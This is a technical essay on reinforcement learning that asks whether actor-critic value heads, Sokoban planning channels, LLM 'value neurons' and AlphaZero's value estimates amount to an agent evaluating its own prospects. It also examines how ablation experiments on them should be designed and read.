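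In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that the policy's gradient is too sparse and noisy to teach a network to interpret images, and that the value error provides a denser signal. But they also argue that value is the wrong thing to teach a policy network. In the Procgen game Ninja, two levels can open with screens that are equivalent except for their colours. In both, the best action is to move right. One of their agents needed 24 steps to finish one such level and 50 to finish the other, so the first screens have different values. With a reward of 10 at the end and the discount factor of 0.999 that Cobbe and colleagues used, the values would be about 9.8 and 9.5. Nothing in the first screen shows how long the level is, so a network can reduce its value error only by memorising which background belongs to which level.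 Memorising this doesn't help the network choose actions, and it is misleading in new levels.

DAAC also uses separate networks, but it gives the policy network an extra head that predicts the advantage of the action taken. The head's loss is $(A_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \hat A_t)^2$. Since an advantage is relative to the value of the state, it should depend less on how much of the level remains. DAAC uses this head only to train features and still takes its actions from the policy head, although an advantage estimate could help an agent choose between actions.

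After training on 200 levels of each game, PPG scored higher than DAAC on those levels (145 to 131, on a scale where PPO scores 100) but lower on new ones (152 to 162). A version of DAAC that predicted values instead of advantages did worse on new levels than the original, so separating the networks doesn't account for the whole gain. Raileanu and Fergus concede that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

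### Later results on sharing

Later work suggests that the case for sharing is less general. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, ran PPO on ten Atari games. Agents with separate networks failed badly with the default settings, which include eight copies of the game running in parallel, but doubling the number of copies prevented this. So at least in those games, separate networks can learn from images without any value gradient reaching the policy network, if the data are varied enough.

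In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that their PPO agents did better on Procgen with separate networks, even when the shared network had four times as many weights. Cobbe and colleagues had found the opposite. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Garcin and colleagues made one pass over each batch of data for the actor and nine for the critic, which fits Cobbe and colleagues' observation that repeated passes help a policy little but a critic a lot.

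Some later work still uses a shared trunk. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) returned to a single trunk with no extra head in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They updated the critic less often but on more data, and used a penalty to keep the value outputs where they were between updates. This removed much of the interference that had motivated separate networks, and their agents learned faster and did better on new Procgen levels than earlier agents of the same general type. Separate networks also remain in use. Van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) described a separate actor and critic in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*.

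### What an actor and a critic each encode

Garcin and colleagues also measured what the features contain. Their tool is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the features $Z$ that a network computes from the screen and the return $V$ that followed in that episode, it is

$$I(Z;V) = \sum_{z,v} p(z,v)\,\log\frac{p(z,v)}{p(z)\,p(v)}$$

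The result is zero if the features and the return are independent, and it grows as the features make the return easier to predict. They measured in the same way how much the features reveal about the agent's current training level, how much the features of two successive screens $Z$ and $Z'$ reveal about the action taken between them, and how easily one can tell successive screens from unrelated ones. They estimated each quantity from 4,096 time steps of play by fully trained agents.

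The table gives the results for PPO on Procgen, as percentage changes from a shared trunk.

| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The training level, $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed, $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| The action between two screens, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens were successive, $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

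Most of this makes sense given what each network has to do. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a faulty part ends the episode. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and neither has to encode how many parts remain. The critic needs this number because more remaining parts mean more reward to come. But the number doesn't indicate whether the current part is faulty, so an agent that had only the critic's features would do best to reject everything.

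The 37% is surprising because one would expect a separate actor to contain less value information than a shared trunk, which the value error trains directly. No value gradient reaches a separate actor, and the assembly-line agent shows that an actor may not need value information at all.

### Why the separate actor held more value information

The only remaining connection between the two networks is the advantage. Garcin and colleagues consider two ways in which value information could reach the actor through it. The actor might learn from its updates to extract the same information as the critic. Or the updates might change how the agent plays, so that it sees screens from which returns are easier to predict. The actor's features would then contain more value information only because its input does.

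To tell these apart, they divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the screens themselves, $O$:

$$C = \min\!\left(\frac{I(Z_A;V)}{I(O;V)},\ 1\right)$$

If the actor had become better at extracting value information, this fraction should have risen. It was 89.3% for the shared trunk and 90.1% for the separate actor, a difference well within measurement error, although the information in the screens did rise. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic biases data collection and that, at least in PPO, the actor doesn't acquire the critic's skill.

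The fraction is a rather weak test because it was already close to its maximum. Even a rise from 89% to 100% would have been a relative gain of only 12%, so better extraction could hardly have explained a 37% increase. The estimator also sometimes underestimates the information in raw screens, which makes the fraction look higher than it is.

An experiment provides some separate support. Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra training objective that arranges its features by differences in value. In most cases, the screens the agent then collected held more information about value, although nothing else about the actor's training had changed.

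How the critic does this is less clear. These agents used $\lambda = 0.95$ rather than 1, so the critic's errors could affect which actions the policy learned to choose. Suppose two routes through a level are equally good, but one passes landmarks that show how far away the exit is. The critic will predict returns more accurately along that route, and its errors elsewhere might make the policy more likely to take the route with landmarks.

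The comparison also changed how many times the networks trained on each batch. The shared network made three passes for both tasks, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine. An agent that plays better, for whatever reason, reaches different screens and earns different returns, which alone could change how predictable the returns are. The 37% therefore can't be attributed to the critic's influence with much confidence.

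### Information that a policy contains and information that it uses

Value information in a policy, whatever its origin, is not enough to count as an evaluation that guides action. High mutual information, like a successful probe, shows only that the return could be predicted well from the features, and the policy may never compute that prediction.

The robot's policy uses the width of the gap to set how hard to push off, and the width also predicts whether the robot will land. So the policy's features contain information about its success, and its actions depend on those features, even if nothing in the network computes a chance of landing. Measuring mutual information therefore can't show that the robot evaluates its chances. To show that, an experimenter would have to make the features indicate a likely fall without changing the width that controls the push-off, and see whether the robot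 then takes the bridge.

Value information can influence actions without serving as an evaluation. If a Ninja agent has learned that black backgrounds are associated with short levels, its policy head may respond arbitrarily to the colour. Raileanu and Fergus blame this kind of accidental dependence for poor play in new levels.

A recent design takes sharing further and lets a part of the critic control behaviour directly. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in eight directions. Its actor blends several basic movement patterns $Y_k$, and its critic blends several basic value estimates $\phi_k$, with the same weights $G_k$ for both:

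$$\mu(s,g) = \sum_k G_k(s,g)\,Y_k(s), \qquad Q(s,a,g) = \sum_k G_k(s,g)\,\phi_k(s,a)$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the robot should walk, and $\mu$ is the average action. Sharing the weights did not measurably reduce performance compared with giving the actor its own. When Capone and colleagues changed the weights by hand, the robot changed direction and speed, so its behaviour depends on them. But the weights encode where the robot should go, and a robot that walked there badly could have the same weights.

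The design also allows fast learning after training. With everything else frozen, the critic's prediction error adjusts the shared weights, and the actor uses the new weights for its next action. A step that goes worse than the critic predicted can therefore change the robot's behavior almost immediately, whereas a PPO policy would need many updates. The robot is still responding to how the last step turned out, not consulting a forecast before it acts.

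### Competing plans in a Sokoban network

A policy may also develop an evaluation of its own that has little to do with its value head. The most detailed evidence comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers much of this network, which learned the game by actor-critic training without any built-in planning procedure. The network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move, and a policy head and a value head that take their input from the final layer.

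The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them represent planned movements, and call these *path channels*. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones.

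The network builds its plans in steps:

- It activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets, and then extends these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The connections that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, which erases the last part of a dead end and lets another route develop.
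- If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other. The one with the stronger activation soon eliminates its rival, an arrangement called *winner-takes-all*.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these mechanisms by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger one normally took over within two moves. After they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network tried to plan a path through the wall. In a larger sample of cases where a plan had faded next to a square with negative activation, reversing the sign prevented the fading 85% of the time in channels for later moves and 49% in channels for imminent ones, where negative activations also have other functions.

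They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute them from a single observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them. This still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment shows that the network relies on its stored plans, but the evidence that it weighs them against each other comes from the more specific interventions.

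The study also illustrates that a probe can find information in a network without isolating what the network uses. Earlier researchers had located the plans with probes that predicted the coming moves well. But editing the activations that the probes had picked out for the player's own movements redirected the player only 21% of the time, compared with 53% when researchers edited the path channels for those movements. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

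The value head plays no part in this planning. A few other channels extract the next move from the winning plan and pass it to the policy head. The value head probably also uses the plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues guess that it counts the active squares. Its output doesn't feed back into the memory, so deleting the value head after training would leave every move unchanged.

### Evaluating a plan or evaluating oneself

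Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to action values because targets raise the activations, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the route with the higher ones. The resemblance is limited, because each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a correct value would be lower for a longer route. When the researchers gave the network two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, that each lacked two squares to reach the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network appears to choose whichever route connects strongly first, which is usually the shorter one because a plan grows by only one square at a time.

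These activations easily meet the use condition, which a PPO critic fails, and they are fairly accurate about whether a route is open. They don't clearly meet the own-prospects condition, because whether a wall blocks a route is a fact about the board, the same for any player. If the floor became slippery and one push in five went astray, the network would replan after each slip, but nothing in the mechanism as described would weaken a route for requiring many risky pushes.

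The path channels are about the agent in the sense that they represent what this particular network is going to do, up to 50 moves ahead. But predicting one's own moves is different from predicting whether they will succeed, because a player can follow a plan exactly and still lose.

Very large boards are a harder case. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on a 40 by 40 board its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares and it fails. When the researchers strengthened the connections that extend plans, the activations carried further and the network solved the level. So on the same board, the activations are weaker in the less capable network, much as the own-prospects condition requires. However, the weak activations cause the failure. They could serve as an estimate only if something else in the network responded to their weakness, for example by abandoning the level. Winner-takes-all only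 compares routes with each other, so a faint plan wins if its rivals are fainter. A Sokoban player could also do little with the information that all its plans are poor, apart from pausing before a move, which this network sometimes does.

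## What removing a value or confidence head can show

Removing an agent's value head can change how it learns as well as how it acts, so a lower success rate afterwards doesn't show that the agent had relied on an evaluation of its own chances. KataGo, for example, was weaker when trained without predicting its opponent's reply, even though it doesn't use that prediction to choose moves. Removing the head can also fail to reveal an evaluation that the agent does use. The Sokoban network would play exactly the same without its value head, because it compares its plans in other parts of the network.

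### Four roles of a jointly trained head

A value or confidence head that trains together with a policy can affect performance in four ways:

- It can reduce the variance of learning, as the baseline in the advantage.
- It can shape the trunk's features, which is all that the extra value head in Phasic Policy Gradient does. A head that predicts a whole distribution of returns can do this too.
- It can influence which data the agent collects, by changing the policy and so the states it visits.
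- It can feed a decision at run time, as AlphaZero's value estimate does in its search.

Only the run-time role meets the use condition. The other three end when training ends, although their effects remain in the weights.

### What each intervention removes

The least selective intervention is to train the agent with the weight $c$ on the head's loss set to zero. The head then learns nothing, so all four roles disappear together unless the designer supplies another baseline.

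A more selective intervention keeps the head and its loss but stops the head's gradient from reaching the trunk. The head still learns to predict, but only from features that the policy's loss has shaped. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) describes the reverse experiment, which keeps the actor-critic loss from training the trunk, so that only extra prediction tasks do. This directly tests how well those tasks shape features.

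Deleting the head after training leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so it can affect only decisions at run time. If another component needs a number from the head, the experimenter has to supply a replacement, and some replacements change more than others. Suppose half the gaps a robot meets are narrow and half are wide, and it lands 90% of its jumps over narrow gaps and 50% over wide ones. A landed jump earns a reward of 1, a missed jump earns 0, and taking a bridge always earns 0.7. A robot that jumps when its estimated chance of landing is above 0.7 will jump the narrow gaps and take the bridge at the wide ones, earning 0.8 on average. If a constant 0 replaces the estimate, the robot always takes the bridge, and if a constant 0.9 does, it always jumps. Either constant lowers the average reward to 0.7, but it also changes how often the robot jumps. Shuffling the estimates between episodes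 lowers the average to 0.7 too, but the robot still jumps half the time. Shuffling therefore removes only the match between jumps and narrow gaps, a selective effect like that of silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in the rats.

None of this affects a policy head that reads value information directly from the trunk. To remove that information, an experimenter can find the direction $w$ (a vector of length 1) along which a probe reads the value from the features $h$, and set every state to the average $m$ along it:

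$$h' = h - (w^\top h - m)\,w$$

A linear probe that reads along $w$ now gives the same output in every state.

The last intervention is to freeze the trained trunk, discard both heads and train a new policy head with a baseline from another source. If the new policy does as well as the old one, the trunk's features were enough to support that performance without the original heads.

| Intervention | Variance reduction | Feature shaping | Influence on data | Run-time decisions |
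|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train without the head's loss | Removed, unless another baseline replaces it | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Keep the head, stop its gradient | Kept, perhaps weaker | Removed | Kept, perhaps changed | Kept, perhaps weaker |
| Delete the head at run time | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Replace its output at run time with a constant, a shuffled value or another episode's value | Kept | Kept | Kept | Information removed |
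| Erase the value direction from the trunk at run time | Kept | Partly undone | Kept | Removed for every component that reads this direction |
| Freeze the trunk, train a new policy head | Removed in retraining | Kept | Removed in retraining | Removed |

### A worked ablation

In an invented example, an agent with a shared trunk succeeds at 80% of its tasks. When its designers retrain it without the value loss, it succeeds at 55%. When they keep the loss but stop its gradient at the trunk, it succeeds at 58%. When they train it normally and delete the value head at run time, it still succeeds at 80%.

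Removing the loss lowers performance by 25 percentage points, from 80% to 55%. Stopping only the gradient from the head into the rest of the network lowers it by 22 points, even though the head still learns and still supplies a baseline, so feature shaping explains most of the drop. Deleting the head at run time does not lower performance, so there is no sign that any decision depends on its output. Someone who saw only the 80% and 55% results could easily have reported that the agent needs its self-evaluation to perform well.

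The 22 points may slightly overstate the effect of feature shaping, because a head given poorer features will probably predict less accurately, which makes the advantages noisier. The designers could avoid this by taking the baseline from a separate critic network in every version. The remaining 3 points may come from variance reduction, the choice of data or chance. If one agent of each kind attempted 200 tasks, the difference between 55% and 58% would have a standard error of about 5 points, even ignoring differences between training runs.

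Even without the value head, the policy head might still use value information in the trunk. If erasing the value direction reduced success to 60%, the policy would depend on something along that direction, but showing that this was an estimate of success would take further work.

### Erasing value information from a language model

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried an intervention of this kind. They trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a problem would be correct. They selected the 1% of activations in a layer with the largest probe weights and called these "value neurons".

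Setting the value neurons to zero in a single early layer reduced the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Across the four layers tested, accuracy ranged from 1.2% to 37.0%. The average was 74.6% after zeroing the same number of random activations, and 76.4% after zeroing activations chosen by a similar probe for the next word. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed much less, rising by 3.6 points on one and falling by 3.0 on the other.

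These controls show that the chosen activations matter for solving mathematics problems, but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on an estimate of its own success. A model that lost only such an estimate might get some problems wrong because it failed to abandon a bad approach, but it should still solve the easy ones. A fall to 1.2% looks more like a loss of the skill itself. The results on factual questions don't rule this out, because those questions need only short answers, whereas a disturbance in a long calculation can build up from step to step.

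The activations could also carry much information other than value. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and note that probes trained on different sets of answers might pick different activations, and that the chosen activations overlap with unusually large ones. They tested several kinds of large or influential activations in one layer, and none had nearly as large an effect. In another layer, though, intervening on activations chosen by a general measure of importance, without using value, lowered performance by 27 points.

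It is also unclear how much the probe's prediction is specific to the model. Across four models and two sets of problems, the probe ranked problems the model would solve above those it would fail 67% of the time. Ranking by question length alone did so 62% of the time, and was more accurate than the probe for one of the models. Much of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from detecting how difficult the problem is.

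### Activations outside the trained range

Setting a normally large activation to zero gives the rest of the network an input it has never received, so its response may have little to do with the information the experimenter meant to remove. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates pathways that are dormant in normal operation, and the resulting behaviour can appear to confirm a hypothesis about how the network normally works.

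Replacing an activation with its value from another episode avoids the crudest version of this problem, because the network has produced each replacement activation before. The combination of activations can still be new. For example, a narrow gap may never have occurred in training alongside the success estimate for a wide one, so it helps to choose episodes that are similar in other respects. A second control is to make an equally large change to activations that don't predict success. If that harms performance as much, the loss of value information probably doesn't explain the original damage.

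### Other parts can compensate

Removal can also produce the opposite error when a network carries the same estimate in several places, because removing one copy may change little even though the network depends on the estimate. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a language model can adopt, prefers *steering*, which means adding to the activations along a direction and watching how behaviour changes. Steering along one copy can visibly change behaviour even when removing that copy does not.

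Steering can't replace ablation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that ablation suggests a feature is necessary under the conditions tested, while steering suggests it is sufficient in some context. A policy that responds to a large artificial change to a feature might not respond to the small variations that occur naturally. Both methods can also take activations out of their normal range.

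An agent trained without a value loss may also compensate during training by learning similar features from the policy loss alone, given enough time. If it performs as well as the original agent, then an agent can reach that performance without the value head, but the original may still have used it.

### Removing a loss changes the rest of training

Removing the value loss also changes the size of the updates to everything else. Many training programs limit the total length of the gradient (*clipping*). Suppose the limit is 1, the policy's gradient has length 1, and the value gradient has length 3 and is perpendicular to it. Their combined length is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.2$, so clipping shrinks the policy's part to about 0.32. Without the value loss, the policy's part keeps its full length of 1, which is about three times as large, although optimisers that rescale their updates cancel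 some of the difference.

*S3AC* (2026), which describes a method for training language models, reports that gradients from a newly added value head dominated the critic's early training. Gradient clipping therefore shrank the much smaller updates to the rest of the critic's network, and the clipping limit was raised from 1 to 10 to reduce the problem. When a policy and value head share a network, removing the value head can similarly change the size of the policy's updates, so the ablation should at least include a version that restores their original size.

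The value loss can also make features worse. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that, in PPO agents with a shared trunk, the value loss reduces the number of independent directions in the features, which harms the policy when rewards are rare. Removing a value loss can therefore both harm and help an agent, and if the two effects cancel, the head will look irrelevant.

Finally, two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different agents. Testing one trained agent many times measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how much the results of training vary, so the sample size for any comparison that involves retraining is the number of trained agents.

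### Critic-free training as a natural ablation

Since 2025, developers of language models have in effect run an ablation of this kind on a very large scale. Many of them train without a critic, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ is compared with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the group. Leave-one-out methods instead subtract the average reward of the other $k-1$ answers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives both formulas:

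$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{leave-one-out}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If one of four answers is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and gives each wrong answer −0.58. The leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −0.33.

The average reward of a group of sampled answers measures the model's chance of answering the question correctly, without a learned critic. Critic-free training therefore keeps much of the variance reduction, but it loses the estimates for positions within an answer, so every word in an answer gets the same advantage.

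Early comparisons depended heavily on how well the critic had been trained. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained a model with 32 billion weights and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It scored 5% with ordinary PPO. Published critic-free results from the same starting model were 47% and 50%. The complete VAPO method, which has a critic, reached 60%, but it reached only 11% without training the critic beforehand, so a poorly trained critic did far worse than no critic. VAPO's advantage over critic-free training can't be credited to the critic alone, because the method changed several other things. Undoing one of them, a looser limit on how far an update can raise the probability of an unlikely word, lowered the score to 46%.

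Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods more closely. Their critic-based method, later used to train the open model GLM-5.2, scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME. GRPO with the same kind of clipping scored 93.5%, and a version that replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on each question scored 79.8%. But training all of the critic's weights, instead of keeping some frozen, gave a score of 90.6%, so a change in how the critic learned lowered the score more than replacing the critic with GRPO did.

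Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that critics which could predict values outside the possible range of rewards made training unstable. When they confined the critic's outputs to that range and did not rescale the advantages in each batch, their method matched or beat a group-based method that used the same total number of answers. The conclusion drawn from removing a critic could therefore depend on whether its outputs were bounded.

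### When the critic's advantage disappears

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), Wei, Pu and colleagues made the largest comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs. They varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts used for each update. When language models learned to complete command-line tasks, those trained with a critic led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. At 2,048, all the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other. In mathematics, the best version with a critic led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied with or beat every version with a critic at 1,024 and 4,096.

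Their explanation uses the angle between an update and the true policy gradient, the direction that would improve the policy fastest. If a method's average update has a cosine of $c$ with that direction, and $\nu$ measures how noisy individual attempts are, then a batch of $B$ attempts has an expected cosine of roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Larger batches reduce the noise but can't correct an average that points slightly the wrong way. Suppose a critic lowers $\nu$ from 1,000 to 100, but its errors also lower $c$ from 1 to 0.9. With 64 attempts, the cosine is 0.56 with the critic and 0.25 without it, but with 16,384 attempts, the values are 0.90 and 0.97. Above about 3,700 attempts, the cosine is higher without the critic. In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient, the formula predicted the cosines with a typical error of 0.015 or less.

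This pattern gives a way to distinguish variance reduction from use at run time. If removing a critic hurts an agent's performance only when batches are small, the likely reason is noise in learning. Removing an input to a run-time decision would usually hurt performance at any batch size. The language-model results are limited because each version of the command-line agent came from a single training run. Larger batches also do not always close the gap, since a simulated running robot still did better with some critics at the largest batch tested, 65,536 attempts.

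Outside language models, critics have been harder to replace. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five standard control tasks with ten seeds each, replacing PPO's critic with substitutes including the batch's average return, a running average and random numbers. PPO with its critic did substantially better on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. The substitutes all performed about equally well, even the random numbers. However, the critic-free agents also used a different discount factor and collected complete episodes before each update, so the critic was not the only difference.

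These experiments show that a model can become very good at mathematics and programming without training alongside a learned critic. They also show that removing a critic can lower scores by many points for reasons unrelated to self-evaluation at run time. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance. If so, the 17.5-point difference between Hou and colleagues' results with a critic and with a running average must come from training.

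GRPO leaves out the critic, but a model trained with it may still be able to evaluate itself. Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons in a model before any reinforcement learning and in two models trained from it. When they compared the top 1% of activations in two of these models, about 28% of those chosen in either model were chosen in both, versus 0.5% for random choices. Information about success was apparently present before reinforcement learning began, so training without a critic would not remove it. Whether the model uses that information has to be tested separately.

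### The minimum test for use at run time

A convincing test starts with a trained agent and does not change its weights. For the robot at the gap, the experimenter would record its estimates over many episodes, then replace each estimate with one recorded at the same stage of another episode. If the robot uses the estimate, it should jump about as often as before, but it should no longer jump narrow gaps more often than wide ones.

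Shuffling the estimate alone does not show the direction of its effect, so the experimenter should also set it to a high and a low value at the same gap, staying within the range seen in training. The robot should jump more often when the value is high.

Some trials should then force the robot to jump regardless of the estimate. If it lands as often as before, the intervention changed its choices but not its skill. If it lands less often, changing the estimate probably disturbed the control of its legs, and the drop in reward is no longer good evidence that the robot uses the estimate to decide whether to jump. An equally large change to activations unrelated to success should have little effect on its choices or landings.

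The test should be repeated on several independently trained robots. If shuffling the estimates made no difference, all five of five robots would do worse by chance only about 3% of the time. If the robots' choices don't change, the experimenter should look for other copies of the estimate in the network's trunk before concluding that the robots don't use one.

Part of this design already exists for language models. Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the model's chance of success. They then had three models write four candidates for each next step and kept the one the probe scored highest. The models solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% when the step was chosen at random. Choosing at random has the same effect as shuffling the four scores, and the models' weights are the same in both cases, so the difference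 comes from using the estimate at run time. However, the search that Xu and colleagues added uses the estimate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use anything similar when they write without the search.

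## Value estimates that steer game-tree search

Unlike the language models that Xu and colleagues tested, AlphaZero always searches when it plays, and the search compares values produced by its value head. Its value estimate is therefore the clearest example so far of an estimate that affects decisions at run time. It is harder to say whether the estimate is about AlphaZero or about the game.

### How AlphaZero searches

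Before each move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. The tree grows in rounds called *simulations*, which Trudeau and Bowling describe step by step:

1. *Selection.* From the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then the highest-scoring branch from the next position, and so on until it takes a branch for the first time.
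2. *Expansion.* It adds the position at the end of that branch to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* The network computes a value and a set of move probabilities for the new position. The probabilities become the *priors* of its branches. If the game has ended there, the actual result takes the place of the value.
4. *Backup.* The program includes the new value in the running average of every branch it followed, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

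The score of move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the branch's average value, $P(s,a)$ its prior, $N(s,a)$ the number of simulations that have followed it, and $N(s)$ the number that have passed through the position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves with a high prior and few visits. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compares the priors to a "first glance" at the board. The priors' influence fades as visits accumulate, so the averages matter more.

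Suppose a position has had 100 visits and $c$ is 1.5. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 19 visits and an average value of 0.30. Their scores are

$$A:\ 0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{10}{71} \approx 0.23, \qquad B:\ 0.30 + 1.5 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{10}{20} \approx 0.38$$

The next simulation therefore follows B. If both averages were zero, A would score 0.13 and B 0.08, so the search chooses B only because of the values. If the next four positions it reached through B each had a value of −0.5, B's average would fall to 0.16 and the search would return to A.

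When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average. (In training, it picks the first moves of each game at random, in proportion to their visits.) If the search in the example stopped after 100 visits, AlphaZero would play A. If the search continued, the averages stayed the same and it tried no moves besides A and B, the next 52 simulations would all follow B, which would then have the most visits. So AlphaZero plays a move with a high average from a few simulations only if that average holds up as the search goes deeper.

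AlphaZero makes these comparisons on a large scale. Silver and colleagues report that it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million in the minute it had for each move. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, searched 70 million a second, but AlphaZero used its network to concentrate on the most promising lines.

### Replacing one of the heads

In an appendix, Neumann and Gros contrast AlphaZero's value head with the critic of an actor-critic agent. They describe the value head as the main influence on AlphaZero's moves and the policy head as secondary. They write that replacing a trained actor-critic agent's critic with a random function would not change its behavior, but doing the same to AlphaZero's value head would produce "an almost random policy". Replacing the policy head with a uniform distribution would, they write, only somewhat weaken AlphaZero's play.

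They offer this as an intuitive explanation and report no experiment. The claim about the actor-critic agent doesn't need one, because the program never reads the critic's output when it acts. The claims about AlphaZero are predictions, and how well they hold probably depends on the details. With a constant value, the search would follow the priors, as Wu pointed out, and a trained network's priors are far from random. Random values would do more damage, because the search would favour branches that happened to get high numbers. But averaging would partly cancel them out, since the average of 70 independent random numbers between −1 and 1 is typically only about 0.07 away from zero. The search would also find some real wins near the end of a game. Uniform priors could do serious harm in a game with hundreds of legal moves, where a short search could barely try each move once.

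The most frequently cited measurements compare play with search to play without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about 1,762 Elo points stronger when it examines 512 positions per move than when it plays without search. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives a difference of about 2,000 points for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. Like Ruoss and colleagues' figures for chess, these measurements don't isolate the value head's contribution.

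A recent experiment changes only the values. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network without a policy head or a tree search. The training target for each position came from looking one move ahead and taking the best result:

$$y(s) = \max_a\big[R(s,a) - \gamma V(s'_a)\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward if the move ends the game. The minus sign is there because the next position's value is from the opponent's point of view. Boige and colleagues then used this network to evaluate positions in AlphaZero's search, keeping AlphaZero's priors and the number of simulations the same.

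They tested the combination on Connect Four and 7 by 7 Hex, games for which they had perfect solvers. Against a solver, the program less often got a worse result than the opening position allowed, at every search length they tested. The new values also improved MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero program, in Othello and 9 by 9 Go at 200 simulations per move. Since the priors and the search stayed the same, the programs must have played better because their value estimates were better.

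Boige and colleagues also tested their value network without a policy head, choosing the move that led to the position the network rated highest. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the network averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move, although it evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. This gives some support to the claim that the policy head matters less. In Othello and Go, however, the same method lost to MiniZero's search. Nobody in these experiments replaced a value head with random numbers, so that prediction remains untested.

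### Is rating a position rating oneself?

Most of the positions AlphaZero evaluates could arise in the game but never do. For each one, the value head estimates how the game would end if AlphaZero's policy played both sides from there. One can therefore argue either that AlphaZero is estimating its own prospects in many possible futures or that it is only evaluating positions.

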